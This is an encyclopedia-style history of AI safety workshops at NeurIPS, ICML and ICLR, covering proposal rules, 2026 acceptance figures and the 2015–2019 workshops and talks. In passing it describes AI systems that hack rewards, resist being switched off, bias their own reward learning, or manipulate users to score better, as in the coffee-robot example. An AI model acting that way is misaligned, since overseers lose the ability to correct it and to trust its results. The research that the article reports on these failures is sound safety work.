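# Safety workshops and tracks at major machine learning conferences

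## How conference workshops and tracks work

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, whether by malfunctioning, being misused or pursuing goals their designers did not intend. Most people who develop these systems work in the larger field of machine learning, in which computers learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Machine learning has three large, general annual conferences: the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, or NIPS until 2018), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Since 2015, researchers concerned with safety have organized workshops, tutorials, competitions and private meetings at or alongside these conferences.

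A safety workshop or track can help people and ideas move between safety research and the rest of machine learning, or it can just gather people who already agree. Which happens depends partly on conference rules unrelated to safety that determine who may propose an event, who chooses among the proposals, and what an author gains by presenting there.

### Why conferences count for more than journals

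Conference papers are the main form of publication in machine learning. In most sciences, researchers build their reputations on journal articles and go to conferences to hear about work in progress. In machine learning, reviewers vet the papers submitted to a conference, and the conference publishes the accepted ones in its proceedings. Hiring committees give an acceptance at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR roughly the weight that biologists give a paper in a leading journal.

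Speed is one reason researchers submit to conferences rather than journals. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* set 6 May as the deadline for full papers and 24 September as the decision date, so authors knew they would have a decision in about twenty weeks and, if accepted, would present in December. Journals take submissions on a rolling basis, with no fixed decision date. Journals do still matter, and *Announcing the NeurIPS 2026 Journal Track* (NeurIPS, 2026) lists 88 papers from three journals whose authors will present them at the conference for "increased visibility". That is few compared with the main track, for which NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 21,575 submissions in 2025, up from 9,467 in 2020. The chairs accepted 5,290 of the 2025 submissions, or 24.5%.

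ICML is similar in size. According to ICML's fact sheet (2026), the July 2026 meeting in Seoul received 24,661 submissions and accepted 6,552 (26.6%). When it opened, 20,456 people had registered to attend in person, compared with 2,429 attendees in 2017, and general registration sold out for the first time.

### The parts of a conference

The main track is the core of the programme and matters most for researchers' careers. Authors submit a full paper (up to nine pages at NeurIPS and eight at ICML, plus appendices). Review is double-blind, so authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. Authors can respond to the reviews before more senior reviewers, called area chairs, recommend a decision.

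NeurIPS runs special tracks for work that the main track's criteria don't suit well. The Datasets and Benchmarks track, renamed Evaluations and Datasets in 2026, takes datasets and tests. The position paper track takes papers that argue for a view instead of reporting a result; NeurIPS (2025) counted nearly 700 submissions in that track's pilot year. Each track has its own chairs and standards, and authors cannot switch a paper to a different track after submitting it. Posters from these two tracks are shown with the others in the main conference, which gives the papers a standing that workshop papers lack.

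Tutorials teach a subject to people who do not yet work on it. Presenters apply to give them, and NeurIPS accepted 19 of 62 proposals, according to its October newsletter (NeurIPS, 2026). In a competition, organizers set a task and score the entries; NeurIPS (2026) selected 16 competitions for this year. Invited speakers do not apply. The conference's organizers choose them, 13 across the three cities of NeurIPS 2026 and six at ICML, so an invitation shows what the organizers think everyone should hear. Socials are informal meet-ups listed in the programme, without papers.

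A workshop is a one-day meeting on a single subject, which volunteers propose and run. At NeurIPS 2026 in Sydney, according to the NeurIPS calendar, tutorials fall on 7 December, the main conference on 8–10 December, and workshops and competitions on 11–12 December. Researchers count workshop papers separately from main-track papers. For example, the Munich Center for Machine Learning announced 110 papers at this year's conference, 94 in the main track and 16 in workshops (MCML, 2026).

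### From proposal to poster

Small groups of researchers propose workshops; the conference does not commission them. For NeurIPS 2026, they could submit proposals from 21 April to 6 June, with three pages on the event and two on the organizers. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, by workshop chairs Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, calls for a focused topic, a list of speakers showing who had already agreed, an estimate of the audience, time for discussion, and a reason for holding the workshop that year. Teams that had run the workshop before had to report how many papers and people it drew.

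A selected team receives a room, microphones, poster boards and five free registrations, but no travel money. Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues (2026) mention in *NeurIPS 2026 Call for Workshops* that some past workshops found outside funding to bring in speakers, so a team with a sponsor can invite people whom other teams can't afford to bring.

The organizers then publish a call for papers. A typical one, for *AI-Native Academia*, a 2026 workshop on how AI is changing research and peer review, offers a short format of up to four pages and a long one of up to nine. NeurIPS suggested 29 August as the deadline for workshop papers and required every workshop to announce its decisions by 29 September. Workshops that missed the September date risked losing their free tickets or even their place. This schedule leaves a month for review, compared with twenty weeks for the main track. The chairs ask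 organizers to find enough reviewers to give each paper three reviews without assigning anyone more than three papers, but a month allows less discussion between authors and reviewers than in the main track. Organizers choose the reviewers themselves, and in a young subfield these will often be people they know, so that group's judgment sets the standard for acceptance.

A workshop runs for seven to nine hours. Invited speakers and a few authors give talks, there is usually a panel, and most authors present their work at posters. The NeurIPS chairs complain that past proposals have included a dozen or more invited speakers, and would like more time for contributed work and open discussion. They also bar organizers from submitting papers to their own workshops or giving talks there, beyond a short introduction. The bar extends to people with close personal ties to an organizer, such as their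 doctoral students. This is a sensible protection against favouritism, but it affects small fields more than large ones, because a professor who helps run the only workshop on a subject shuts their own students out of it.

### What non-archival status allows, and what it costs

All NeurIPS workshop papers are non-archival, which means the conference leaves them out of its proceedings and authors may submit the same work elsewhere. Under the NeurIPS *Main Track Handbook* (2026), reviewers treat an overlapping paper at an archival venue as prior work, which can lead to rejection, but authors may submit the same work to both a non-archival workshop and the main track. Some workshops encourage this. The organizers of *NeuroAI*, a 2024 workshop on neuroscience and AI, encouraged authors to submit short versions of papers then under review at the main conference.

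An author can therefore present a half-finished idea, collect objections and publish an improved version later. The next conference deadline can be only weeks away. This year's NeurIPS workshops end on 13 December, and the next ICML deadline is 22 January, according to *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027* by Huang, Mairal and colleagues.

A workshop paper adds little to a CV, and it makes the idea public, so others may develop it faster. Doctoral students in a subfield that exists only in workshops have almost no publications that a hiring committee will count.

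Workshops are also at a disadvantage because papers are supposed to move from them to the main conference, not back. The NeurIPS chairs do not want workshops to present work from the main conference or work already published at another machine learning conference. In 2026 the suggested workshop deadline fell almost four weeks before the main-track decisions, so an author could have the same work under review at both. If the main track accepted it, the rule would remove it from the workshop. Applied strictly, the rule leaves workshops with papers that were rejected from the main track or have not yet been submitted to it. It is hard to know how strictly organizers apply it.

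Organizers also decide whether to put accepted papers online. If they do not, a paper's title may be its only public record, which makes it hard to determine years later what a workshop led to.

### Selection in 2026

NeurIPS received 477 workshop proposals for 2026, of which 454 were valid. In August it announced that it had accepted 102 (NeurIPS, 2026). ICML received 247 proposals for 44 places.

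| Conference | Valid proposals | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, all three cities | 454 | 102 | 22.5% |
| – Sydney | about 223 | 48 | 21.5% |
| – Paris | about 110 | 28 | 25.4% |
| – Atlanta | about 110 | 26 | 23.6% |
| ICML, Seoul | 247 | 44 | 17.8% |

The proposal counts for the cities are calculated from the published rates. They add up to about 443, which is eleven fewer than the total, and no reason is given for the difference.

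A workshop proposal at ICML therefore had worse odds of acceptance than a paper, which is a recent change. Neu and Paquette (2026), in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*, report about 150 proposals the previous year. With that many, the same 44 places would have gone to 29% of applicants.

The two conferences selected proposals differently. NeurIPS invited 1,021 reviewers and recruited 353. At least two reviewers assessed each proposal, for a total of at least 908 reviews, an average of between two and three per reviewer. Six chairs then made the decisions using the reviews, but they also aimed for a balance among research areas, so proposals in crowded areas faced stiffer competition.

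The chairs, Neu and Paquette, reviewed all the proposals themselves, without outside reviewers, to keep decisions consistent. In the first round they divided the proposals between them, about 124 each if they split them evenly. They dropped those with unconfirmed speakers, vague roles for the organizers or a topic that would not interest ICML's audience, and kept about 70. Then they grouped these by topic, reread them all and chose the final list over several video calls. They acknowledge that the last cuts reflected their "personal taste as scientists". They also say that all 70 would have made great workshops, so about 26 good proposals were rejected for lack of space. A rejection in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the conference was hostile to a subject, and an acceptance may depend partly on who the chairs were.

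A fashionable topic hurts a workshop proposal as much as it helps. At least 60 of the ICML proposals, about a quarter, had some form of "agentic AI" (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) in the title, and the chairs accepted only a handful of them. Safety proposals have a milder version of this problem. In ICML's call for workshops, the chairs gave "AI Safety" as an example of a topic that has broad interest but will probably not set a proposal apart, and recommended something like "Uncertainty Representation under Distribution Shifts" instead. Organizers who follow this advice will give safety workshops narrower names, as some workshops on the 2026 lists already have, so counting titles that contain "safety" will miss them.

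New rules also limit how much of the programme one group can occupy. For 2026, NeurIPS refused proposals with more than eight organizers and let nobody appear on more than two proposals. A team that broke the second rule could have its proposal rejected, and nearly everyone complied, with five exceptions. ICML introduced the same cap of eight and asked organizers to declare their other proposals. *Guidance for ICLR 2026 Workshop Proposals*, by Araujo, Dieng and colleagues, applies both limits and also allows each person to be listed as a speaker on only two proposals. Under these rules, a few well-known safety researchers could not put their names to half a dozen events at one conference.

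Conferences have different official policies on workshops that return year after year. At NeurIPS and ICLR, belonging to a series neither helps nor hurts a proposal, though the chairs expect a returning team to include new organizers. ICML's chairs warned in their call that a first or second edition has a better chance than a tenth, because they want to give new people and themes a turn. Neu and Paquette say that the choice between a returning team and a new group with the same topic varied from case to case. Some long series survive, and the NeurIPS list for 2026 includes an eighth workshop on robot learning and a sixth on mathematical reasoning. But each of them had to win its place again, so a community that wants to meet every year cannot count on a workshop slot.

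### Four tests of a bridge

Four kinds of evidence help show whether a workshop moves people and work between safety research and the wider field or gathers people who already agree.

The easiest outcome to count is how many of a safety workshop's papers go on to the main track, where reviewers from outside the workshop's circle judge them by the field's ordinary standards. But authors may send the same paper to both, so many of these papers would have reached the main track without the workshop, and a high count may mean only that the workshop attracted strong authors. A low count is also ambiguous, because workshops exist partly for ideas that will not work out.

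Besides the papers, it matters whether a workshop's organizers, speakers and participants come from both the safety community and the wider machine learning field. Workshop websites name the organizers and speakers, so readers can check who they were decades later, but lists of attendees hardly ever exist. The NeurIPS chairs encourage mixed teams by counting a range of institutions and viewpoints in a proposal's favour. However, an employer's name is a poor guide to which community a researcher belongs to, since someone at a large company may have come from the safety community a year before.

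A subject can also spread through the main programme, into invited talks, tutorials, special tracks and ordinary papers, until it no longer needs a separate workshop. For safety, the signs in 2026 are mixed. NeurIPS listed 21 topics in its main-track call, and none is safety or alignment (making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend). The nearest is "Socio-technical aspects of AI". ICML listed AI safety and ethics among the fields of its six invited speakers. The omission from the NeurIPS list should not count for much, because the list is explicitly incomplete and an author can submit a safety paper under deep learning or language models. Talks and published papers are better evidence of how far the subject has spread.

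The last criterion is whether a stranger could take part. A workshop meets it if it has a public call for papers and is open to anyone registered for the conference. ICML socials also meet it, since registered attendees need no signup or separate admission, according to the conference's blog. An invitation-only meeting does not, however varied its guest list. Openness is still a matter of degree, because a newcomer needs a ticket, travel money and often a visa, and ICML's tickets ran out this year. ICLR encourages workshops to accept very short papers, partly to reach people who don't normally publish at machine learning conferences.

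An event can do well on one of these and badly on another. A closed meeting between safety researchers and sceptical professors may change more minds than an open-call workshop whose authors all knew each other already.

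## 2015–2017: the first safety symposium and workshops

In 2014, machine learning researchers heard warnings about dangerous AI mostly from people outside their field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that outthink people, and Elon Musk, an early investor in the AI company DeepMind, compared building AI to summoning a demon. This seemed ridiculous to researchers whose software was only starting to recognize speech and objects in photographs. Still, a few of them discussed the warnings at the banquet after NIPS 2014 and agreed that they should join the debate, because otherwise someone else would speak for them.

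The committee planning NIPS 2015 feared that a few large subjects, such as deep learning, would dominate the conference. To give such subjects their own space, it brought back symposia, long sessions on topics of wide interest, which NIPS had dropped some years earlier. The committee picked three, including one on machine learning's effects on society that Adrian Weller, Michael Osborne and Murray Shanahan had proposed.

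### Algorithms Among Us

The symposium ran through the afternoon and evening of 10 December 2015 in Montreal. The organizers' motives were partly defensive. In their announcement on the website of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, *Algorithms Among Us*, 2015), they warned that researchers who stayed out of the public debate could become its victims, as they thought had happened in genetic engineering. One panel discussed jobs, law and privacy, and another discussed whether, how and when human-level AI would come. After dinner, Bostrom spoke, Percy Liang of Stanford explained how hard it is to specify what an AI system should do, and a last panel discussed which research was already worth starting. The programme included no contributed papers.

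*The AI Wars* (Conn, 2015) and *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (Krakovna, 2015) are detailed reports by two people from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from new technology. Conn and Krakovna had both helped with the event, and Krakovna was both a researcher and an advocate of safety research, so they had reasons to want it to go well.

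The organizers had invited prominent sceptics to speak. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, had once compared worrying about human-level AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and this time he changed the planet to the star system Alpha Centauri. According to Krakovna, Ng argued that even the best forecasters cannot see five years ahead, so predictions beyond that are useless. Shanahan replied that if nobody knows anything past five years, nobody can rule out human-level AI in twenty. His reply is correct, but it establishes only a possibility and gives no reason to start work now. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, argued for starting now because a framework for handling the problem takes time to build. Legg thought AI safety "both overblown and underemphasized", and named research that could begin at once, including ways to keep a system's goals stable,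 to interrupt it, and to contain it during testing.

Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI research, made a different objection. He said that people harm each other because of instincts that evolution gave them, and that there is no reason to build a drive for self-preservation into a machine. This argument does not cover a machine that resists being switched off only because that would stop it from finishing its task. Interruptibility, which is on Legg's list, is meant to address that case.

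The two sides partly switched positions on near-term harm. Ng called unemployment the biggest challenge, while LeCun pointed out that the world had recovered from the job losses caused by the steam engine. Bostrom was unexpectedly optimistic, noting that aristocrats, children and retirees had always enjoyed life without jobs.

Conn concluded that the speakers disagreed mostly about when to start work on safety, and hardly at all about whether to do it. This understates the disagreement, since Ng was glad that somebody was studying the ethics of AI but did not want to spend his own time on it. The symposium still worked well as a meeting of people who disagreed, and attendees received it warmly. By then, LeCun had proposed another meeting on the future of AI, to be held in New York in January 2016.

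### Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild

Even Ng allowed that someone ought to work on safety, and whoever did needed problems that a machine learning researcher could recognize as research. The best-known list was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and three colleagues published in June 2016. It listed five: avoiding harmful side effects, preventing "reward hacking" (scoring well in a way the designer did not intend), supervising a system when human feedback is scarce, exploring without causing disasters, and coping with inputs unlike the training data.

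Steinhardt also helped organize "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild", a workshop held in New York that same week at ICML 2016. In the call for papers, *CfP*, Steinhardt (2016) asked how anyone can be confident that a system that worked in the past will go on working. Steinhardt organized the workshop with Liang, Weller and Tom Dietterich, who had opened the Montreal symposium, and with two researchers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit concerned with the long-term dangers of AI. The workshop returned at NIPS 2016 in Barcelona and at ICML 2017 in Sydney.

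The technical problem arises because most machine learning assumes that the inputs a system receives in use come from the same probability distribution as its training data. Under that assumption, a developer can train a system on one sample, measure its error on another sample from the same source, and expect roughly that error in use. If the training data come from a distribution P and the later inputs from a different distribution Q, a low average error under P gives almost no information about the error under Q when Q is full of cases that P hardly ever produces. Steinhardt included the extreme case in which P and Q do not overlap at all. Hostile inputs are harder still because an attacker looks for the input on which the system does worst, so the developer has to worry about the largest error over everything the attacker could submit rather than the average.

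For the 2017 edition the organizers divided the subject into three, in the abstract that appears as ICML's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*:

- Robustness means continuing to work despite hostile inputs, a shift from P to Q, corrupted data, or a model too simple to represent the real pattern.
- Awareness means detecting that conditions have changed, or that the system's confidence no longer matches how often it is right.
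- Adaptation means adjusting to new situations or new objectives.

When a self-driving car trained on dry roads encounters snow, it needs robustness to stay in its lane, awareness to detect that its braking estimates are now wrong, and adaptation to learn winter driving. If it had only awareness, it could still pull over.

The headings were not new in 2017, and they changed from one edition to the next:

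| Edition | Headings in the abstract | Further topics in the call for papers |
|---|---|---|
| ICML 2016 | robustness, adaptation, monitoring | – |
| NIPS 2016 | robustness, awareness, adaptation, monitoring | value learning |
| ICML 2017 | robustness, awareness, adaptation | monitoring, value alignment, reward hacking, human factors |

Alignment appears in the right-hand column. For Barcelona, Steinhardt's second call, *CfP* (2016), listed value learning (working out from people what a system should aim for) as one of five equal subjects, but the abstract in the conference programme left it out. For Sydney, *Final call for Papers for ICML 2017 Workshop on Reliable Machine Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2017) asked for papers on value alignment and reward hacking, well below the three headings. The organizers may have been tactful, or they may not have settled how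 to divide the subject. Either way, a researcher with no interest in superintelligence could read the abstract and find a familiar problem. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, described AI experts as split between "presentists" and "futurists", and both could work on reliability. The gap between P and Q matters to a carmaker whose cars must deal with snow this winter, and it also worries people who expect systems too numerous or too fast for humans to supervise.

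### What people presented

The talks in Barcelona were mostly about engineering and security. The workshop book lists twelve (NIPS, 2016), including talks on a checklist for production software, finding exploitable bugs in machine learning programs, and testing a collision-avoidance system for aircraft.

Yishay Mansour's talk is a good example of the theoretical work. A predictor has to infer a fact about the world from an observation that an adversary may have altered, using one of a finite set of rules that the predictor knows. Mansour treated this as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. He considered one version in which the adversary must choose a rule in advance and another in which it can see the true observation before choosing. For both, Mansour and colleagues found near-optimal strategies for the predictor that a computer can calculate efficiently. Assuming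 that the predictor knows a finite set of possible rules is a strong assumption, since real attackers do not disclose their methods in advance.

Zachary Lipton and colleagues tried to stop agents that learn by trial and error from repeating catastrophic mistakes. Once an agent learns to avoid a catastrophe, examples of it become rare in the agent's recent training data, and eventually the agent forgets and makes the same mistake again. Their remedy, "intrinsic fear", is a second model that estimates how likely a situation is to end in catastrophe within a set number of steps. The agent loses reward for entering situations that the second model rates as dangerous. Someone has to define the catastrophes, and the agent has to cause a few before the second model can learn to predict them.

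Only one of the twelve talks, "Learning Reliable Objectives" by Anca Dragan of Berkeley, had a title about what a system should aim for. Dragan's papers from those years show the approach. One of them, a main-track paper at the same conference with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and two colleagues, was on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a machine watches a person act and infers the reward, the numerical score that the person seems to be maximizing. In the cooperative version, the person knows that the machine is learning and teaches it. *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016* (Krakovna, 2016) gives the example of someone showing a robot how to make coffee instead of letting it watch coffee being made.

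A year later Dragan and four co-authors took up the case where a designer writes the reward down and gets it wrong. The example in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) is again a car in snow. Its designer was thinking of clean roads, so a car that follows the written reward faithfully will drive too fast on snowy ones. The authors therefore treat the written reward as evidence about the true one, by Bayes' rule:

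P(true reward | written reward, training world) ∝ P(written reward | true reward, training world) × P(true reward)

The first factor on the right is high when the written reward would have produced good behaviour in the world the designer imagined. Many possible true rewards make this factor equally high, because they differ only about things absent from that world, such as snow. The machine stays uncertain which of them is correct and, in a new situation, chooses a plan that avoids doing badly under any likely one. In the workshop's terms this is a failure of reliability, since the inputs have changed, but perfect perception and driving would not fix it.

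Two posters in Barcelona focused more on long-term questions. Stuart Armstrong and Jan Leike studied an agent that learns its reward while also trying to maximize it, which gives it an incentive to bias its learning towards a reward that is easy to earn. Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell and Stuart Russell examined the drawbacks of making robots too willing to let people switch them off.

CSER, which helped sponsor the Barcelona edition, counts 29 papers there and describes them all as AI safety papers. Whether they all qualify depends on how broadly the term is defined. Krakovna's selection of work relevant to long-term safety at NIPS 2016 included three from the workshop: the two posters and the paper on intrinsic fear. The selection covered only highlights, so three is a minimum, but the workshop's programme also included a debugger for Google's TensorFlow software. The loose definition probably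 made the workshop a better place for safety researchers to meet people who build and attack working systems.

### Aligned Artificial Intelligence

At NIPS 2017 in Long Beach, largely the same group took a more direct approach. Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and David Duvenaud, who had all been organizers in Barcelona, joined Dragan and David Krueger to run a workshop with alignment in its name. *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, by Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and colleagues, set out three challenges: learning complicated rewards that reflect what people want, engineering reliable systems, and coping with the limited knowledge and reasoning of both machines and their users. Reliability, which had been the broader topic that included value learning the year before, was now treated as one part of alignment.

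The speakers changed accordingly, and there were no talks on production checklists or aircraft. Paul Christiano talked about learning from human feedback, Leike about learning reward functions, and Owain Evans about teaching machines to predict the judgments people reach after long deliberation. Outsiders also spoke. Satinder Singh, an established reinforcement learning researcher, discussed when a machine should ask its user about possible side effects, and Anqi Liu presented work on shifting data, as in Barcelona. Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, compared rewards to contracts. No contract covers every eventuality, so people rely on courts and social norms to fill the gaps, but a machine with an incomplete reward has nothing comparable to rely on.

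Ian Goodfellow had also spoken in Barcelona, on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often slightly, to make a model err. In Long Beach, Goodfellow told an audience interested in alignment that anyone who wants to use alignment to guarantee safety probably needs to solve adversarial robustness first (*Adversarial Robustness for Aligned AI*, Goodfellow, 2017). Goodfellow was unsure that alignment was the best route to safety, since people's values differ and some people have bad ones.

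The argument defines alignment broadly, as learning and respecting human preferences. Under that definition, object recognition is also alignment, because it means learning how people prefer to label pictures. Machine learning researchers had therefore worked on alignment for decades, with discouraging results. If a network has learned from people to score how much an image looks like an aeroplane, an attacker can search for the image with the highest score and find one that the network scores very highly but a person does not see as an aeroplane. Similarly, a network could learn from people to score how good a situation is, and an agent could search for the situation with the highest score. The agent would be doing the same thing as the attacker, though without ill will, so its search should produce the same kind of result.

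Many alignment proposals, including work by Hadfield-Menell that Goodfellow cited, rely on the machine being uncertain in unfamiliar cases. Such caution does not obviously help against adversarial examples, because networks are often more confident about them than about ordinary inputs they get right.

The weakest step in this argument is the claim that maximizing a reward puts a network in "exactly the same situation" as an attack. An attacker can set every pixel, but an agent can only reach situations that are possible in its environment, which may not include the worst inputs. Goodfellow partly conceded this under future work, proposing that researchers study the inputs that reward-maximizers would actually visit instead of tiny changes to images.

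Later evidence supports the mechanism. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton tested it in 2022 by training language models against a learned reward while a separate model stood in for the true reward. The true score at first rose with the learned score, then fell as training continued. The claim that adversarial robustness had to come first has held up less well, at least for useful products. Companies trained chatbots on human feedback and sold them to millions of people without solving adversarial robustness, partly by limiting how far training could move a model from its starting point. This does not refute the claim about guarantees, because Goodfellow had said that alignment could improve products before it was dependable enough for safety. Robustness was also harder to achieve than the defences in the talk suggested. One of them, thermometer encoding, feeds a network coarse steps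 instead of exact pixel values. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke it within about two months, and their attack reduced the accuracy of an image classifier that relied on it alone to zero.

### How mainstream safety looked

Krakovna's yearly reports give a participant's view of how attitudes to safety changed. Krakovna wrote as an advocate, and by January 2017 worked at DeepMind as well as the Future of Life Institute (FLI), according to the title slide of Krakovna (2017), in *Highlights from Asilomar workshop on Beneficial AI*. In 2015 the safety news was the symposium, at a conference of almost 4,000 people. In 2016, when almost 6,000 attended, Krakovna listed technical papers. The events on interpretability and law dealt with near-term safety, and the reliability workshop also covered long-term problems, but most of the long-term papers concerned inverse reinforcement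 learning and Krakovna wished for more variety. In 2017 Krakovna wrote, in a passage quoted in a newsletter on FLI's site, that near-term safety had become mainstream and long-term safety was "slowly going mainstream".

The first half of the claim is easy to believe, since Kate Crawford gave a keynote on bias at the conference. For the second half, Krakovna pointed to the alignment workshop and several talks in the main programme. David Abel, a reinforcement learning researcher who published notes on the conference, also had the impression that safety research was starting to mix with the wider field. *Inverse Reward Design* offers some firmer evidence from the main track. It was chosen for a full talk, and in NIPS's published reviews of the paper (2017), one reviewer praised its "useful new perspectives on the value alignment problem", using the term as though it needed no defence. However,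 three of the paper's five authors, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and Dragan, had organized the year's safety workshops. At this stage, the connection between the workshops and the main track depended on a few people who were already active in both.

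## 2018–2021: workshops on robustness, uncertainty and safe reinforcement learning

Between 2018 and 2021, most workshops that dealt with safety had names like "Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning", and researchers who had never thought about superintelligence could find them useful. People from the earlier reliability and alignment workshops helped run several of them but no longer had to supply most of the papers. Those came mainly from researchers working on older technical problems, three of which came up repeatedly.

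### Three established problems

The first problem is robustness to adversarial examples. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of an image's 10,000 pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. The weights average 0.05 in size, and a total of 2.5 means 92% confidence that the picture shows a cat. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves every pixel in the direction that lowers the total. The total falls by 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 5, to −2.5, and confidence in "cat" drops to 8%, although a person would hardly notice the change.

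Deep networks are more complicated but have the same weakness. The usual defence, adversarial training, teaches the network to classify the worst version of each image that the attacker could produce:

minimize over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, x for an image, y for its correct label, and δ for the attacker's change, whose size cannot exceed ε. The permitted changes form a "norm ball" around the image. A sticker on a stop sign is a change outside the ball, so this training may not help against it.

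The second problem is calibration. A model is well calibrated if it is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Suppose a hospital's model reports 90% confidence on each of 100 scans and gets 90 right. After the hospital buys a new scanner, the model gets only 60 out of 100 right but still reports 90% confidence, so the doctors have no warning to check more of its answers. The organizers of the ICML 2019 workshop on uncertainty gave the example of a network trained on handwritten digits that is highly confident when classifying pictures of cats. The network has to divide its confidence among the ten digits because it has no "none of these" option.

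Maksym Andriushchenko explained at that workshop why ReLU networks, a common type, are overconfident about inputs unlike their training data. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, and far enough from the training data it follows a single piece, so the gap between its two highest scores usually keeps growing with distance. With two possible labels, a gap of 1 means 73% confidence and a gap of 10 means 99.995%. The abstract in the workshop book from ICML (2019) also proposes training the network to have low confidence far from the data, which barely affects its accuracy on ordinary inputs.

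In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns from the rewards. A delivery robot that learns this way may find out about a staircase by falling down it. One common approach sets a budget for such accidents:

maximize E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ d

If a fall has a cost of 1 and the limit d is 0.001, the robot is allowed to fall on average once in a thousand trips. Meeting the limit is hardest early in training, when the robot does not yet know which actions cause falls. Zac Kenton and colleagues trained agents in a few simple grid worlds and tested how well they avoided catastrophes in new ones. Combining several networks helped, as did training a separate classifier to block dangerous actions, though the two methods balanced safety and performance differently. Vanessa Kosoy studied theoretically an agent that hands some decisions to an adviser who knows where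 the traps are. She proved that the agent's average loss per step, compared with the best possible behaviour, shrinks towards zero.

### Safe Machine Learning at ICLR 2019

Kenton and Kosoy both presented this work at Safe Machine Learning, an ICLR workshop in New Orleans on 6 May 2019. ICLR had previously run a single track for all workshop papers, and this was the first year it hosted workshops on particular topics. About 100 people came, according to Krakovna's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019). Of the eight organizers, Krakovna, Silvia Chiappa, Ray Jiang and Jonathan Uesato worked at DeepMind. Adrià Garriga-Alonso and Adrian Weller were at Cambridge, Andrew Trask at Oxford and Christina Heinze-Deml at ETH Zürich.

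A main aim was to bring together people working on near-term and long-term safety. The organizers also wanted to persuade ICLR's audience that a good effect on society "does not come for free", as they put it in the abstract, ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning*. They borrowed a division of the subject that DeepMind's safety researchers had published the year before:

- Specification means defining what the system is for. Its topics included reward hacking, side effects and fairness.
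- Robustness means designing the system to withstand disturbances. Its topics included changing data, worst-case performance, formal verification and safe exploration.
- Assurance means monitoring, understanding and controlling the system before and during use. Its topics included interpretability, privacy and making sure that people can interrupt an agent.

This gave alignment a better place than it had at the reliability workshops. Each heading also grouped near-term problems with long-term ones. Someone worried about bias in hiring data and someone worried about an agent that games its reward both have to specify what they want from a system.

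The organizers made it easy to take part by asking for only four pages and letting authors submit the same work elsewhere (call for papers, ICLR, *SafeML2019*, 2019). They also recruited reviewers from different communities. The 44 people listed on the workshop's site (ICLR, 2019) include the alignment researchers Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and Rohin Shah, as well as Nicholas Carlini, who specialized in attacking neural networks, and Solon Barocas, who worked on fairness.

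Each of the three areas had one invited and one contributed talk. For example, Dylan Hadfield-Menell spoke on learning human values, and Cynthia Rudin argued that interpretable models need not be less accurate. Avraham Ruderman presented a search for situations in which an apparently competent agent fails. The search turned up simple mazes where the agent never found the goal.

The papers were less balanced than the talks. The counts below are Krakovna's, and the right-hand column sorts them by the workshop's own headings.

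| Subject | Papers | Heading |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 14 | robustness |
| Interpretability | 5 | assurance |
| Long-term safety and alignment | 5 | two specification, two robustness, one on regulation |
| Safe reinforcement learning | 3 | robustness |
| Other robustness | 3 | robustness |
| Fairness | 2 | specification |
| Verification | 2 | robustness |
| Privacy | 1 | assurance |
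| Total | 35 | |

Robustness therefore accounts for 24 of the 35 papers and specification for four. Half of the near-term submissions and 14 of the 30 accepted near-term papers were on adversarial examples, so the reviewers do not seem to have caused this imbalance. A more likely cause is that the subject suited people who needed publications. Standard image collections and published attacks were available, and a new defence could be judged by its accuracy under attack, a single number. Alignment researchers had few shared tests of this kind in 2019. Several of the robustness papers later appeared at NeurIPS or ICML.

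### Hidden incentives and quantilization

The two alignment papers on specification both made their subject measurable. David Krueger and colleagues studied how a change in training method can give a system an unintended incentive. In their example, as Krakovna retells it, a household robot predicts whether its owner will want coffee. It is right on 70% of ordinary mornings but on 95% of mornings when it has woken its owner early. If the robot is trained only on the immediate result of each action, it has no incentive to wake its owner, because the benefit comes later, when it makes its prediction.

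Suppose the developers add meta-learning, in which an outer process improves the learning itself. The process runs many versions of the robot for a month, then copies the ones with the highest total scores. Versions that wake their owners score close to 95%, so the process copies them, although waking people was never part of the task. The incentive existed from the start, but only the outer process acts on it. Krueger and colleagues produced this behaviour in experiments and reduced it by moving learners between environments, so that a version that makes one household predictable soon has to predict another.

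Robustness researchers usually treat changes in the data as coming from outside the system, as when snow falls on a road. Here the system causes the change, so better performance on shifted data would not solve the problem.

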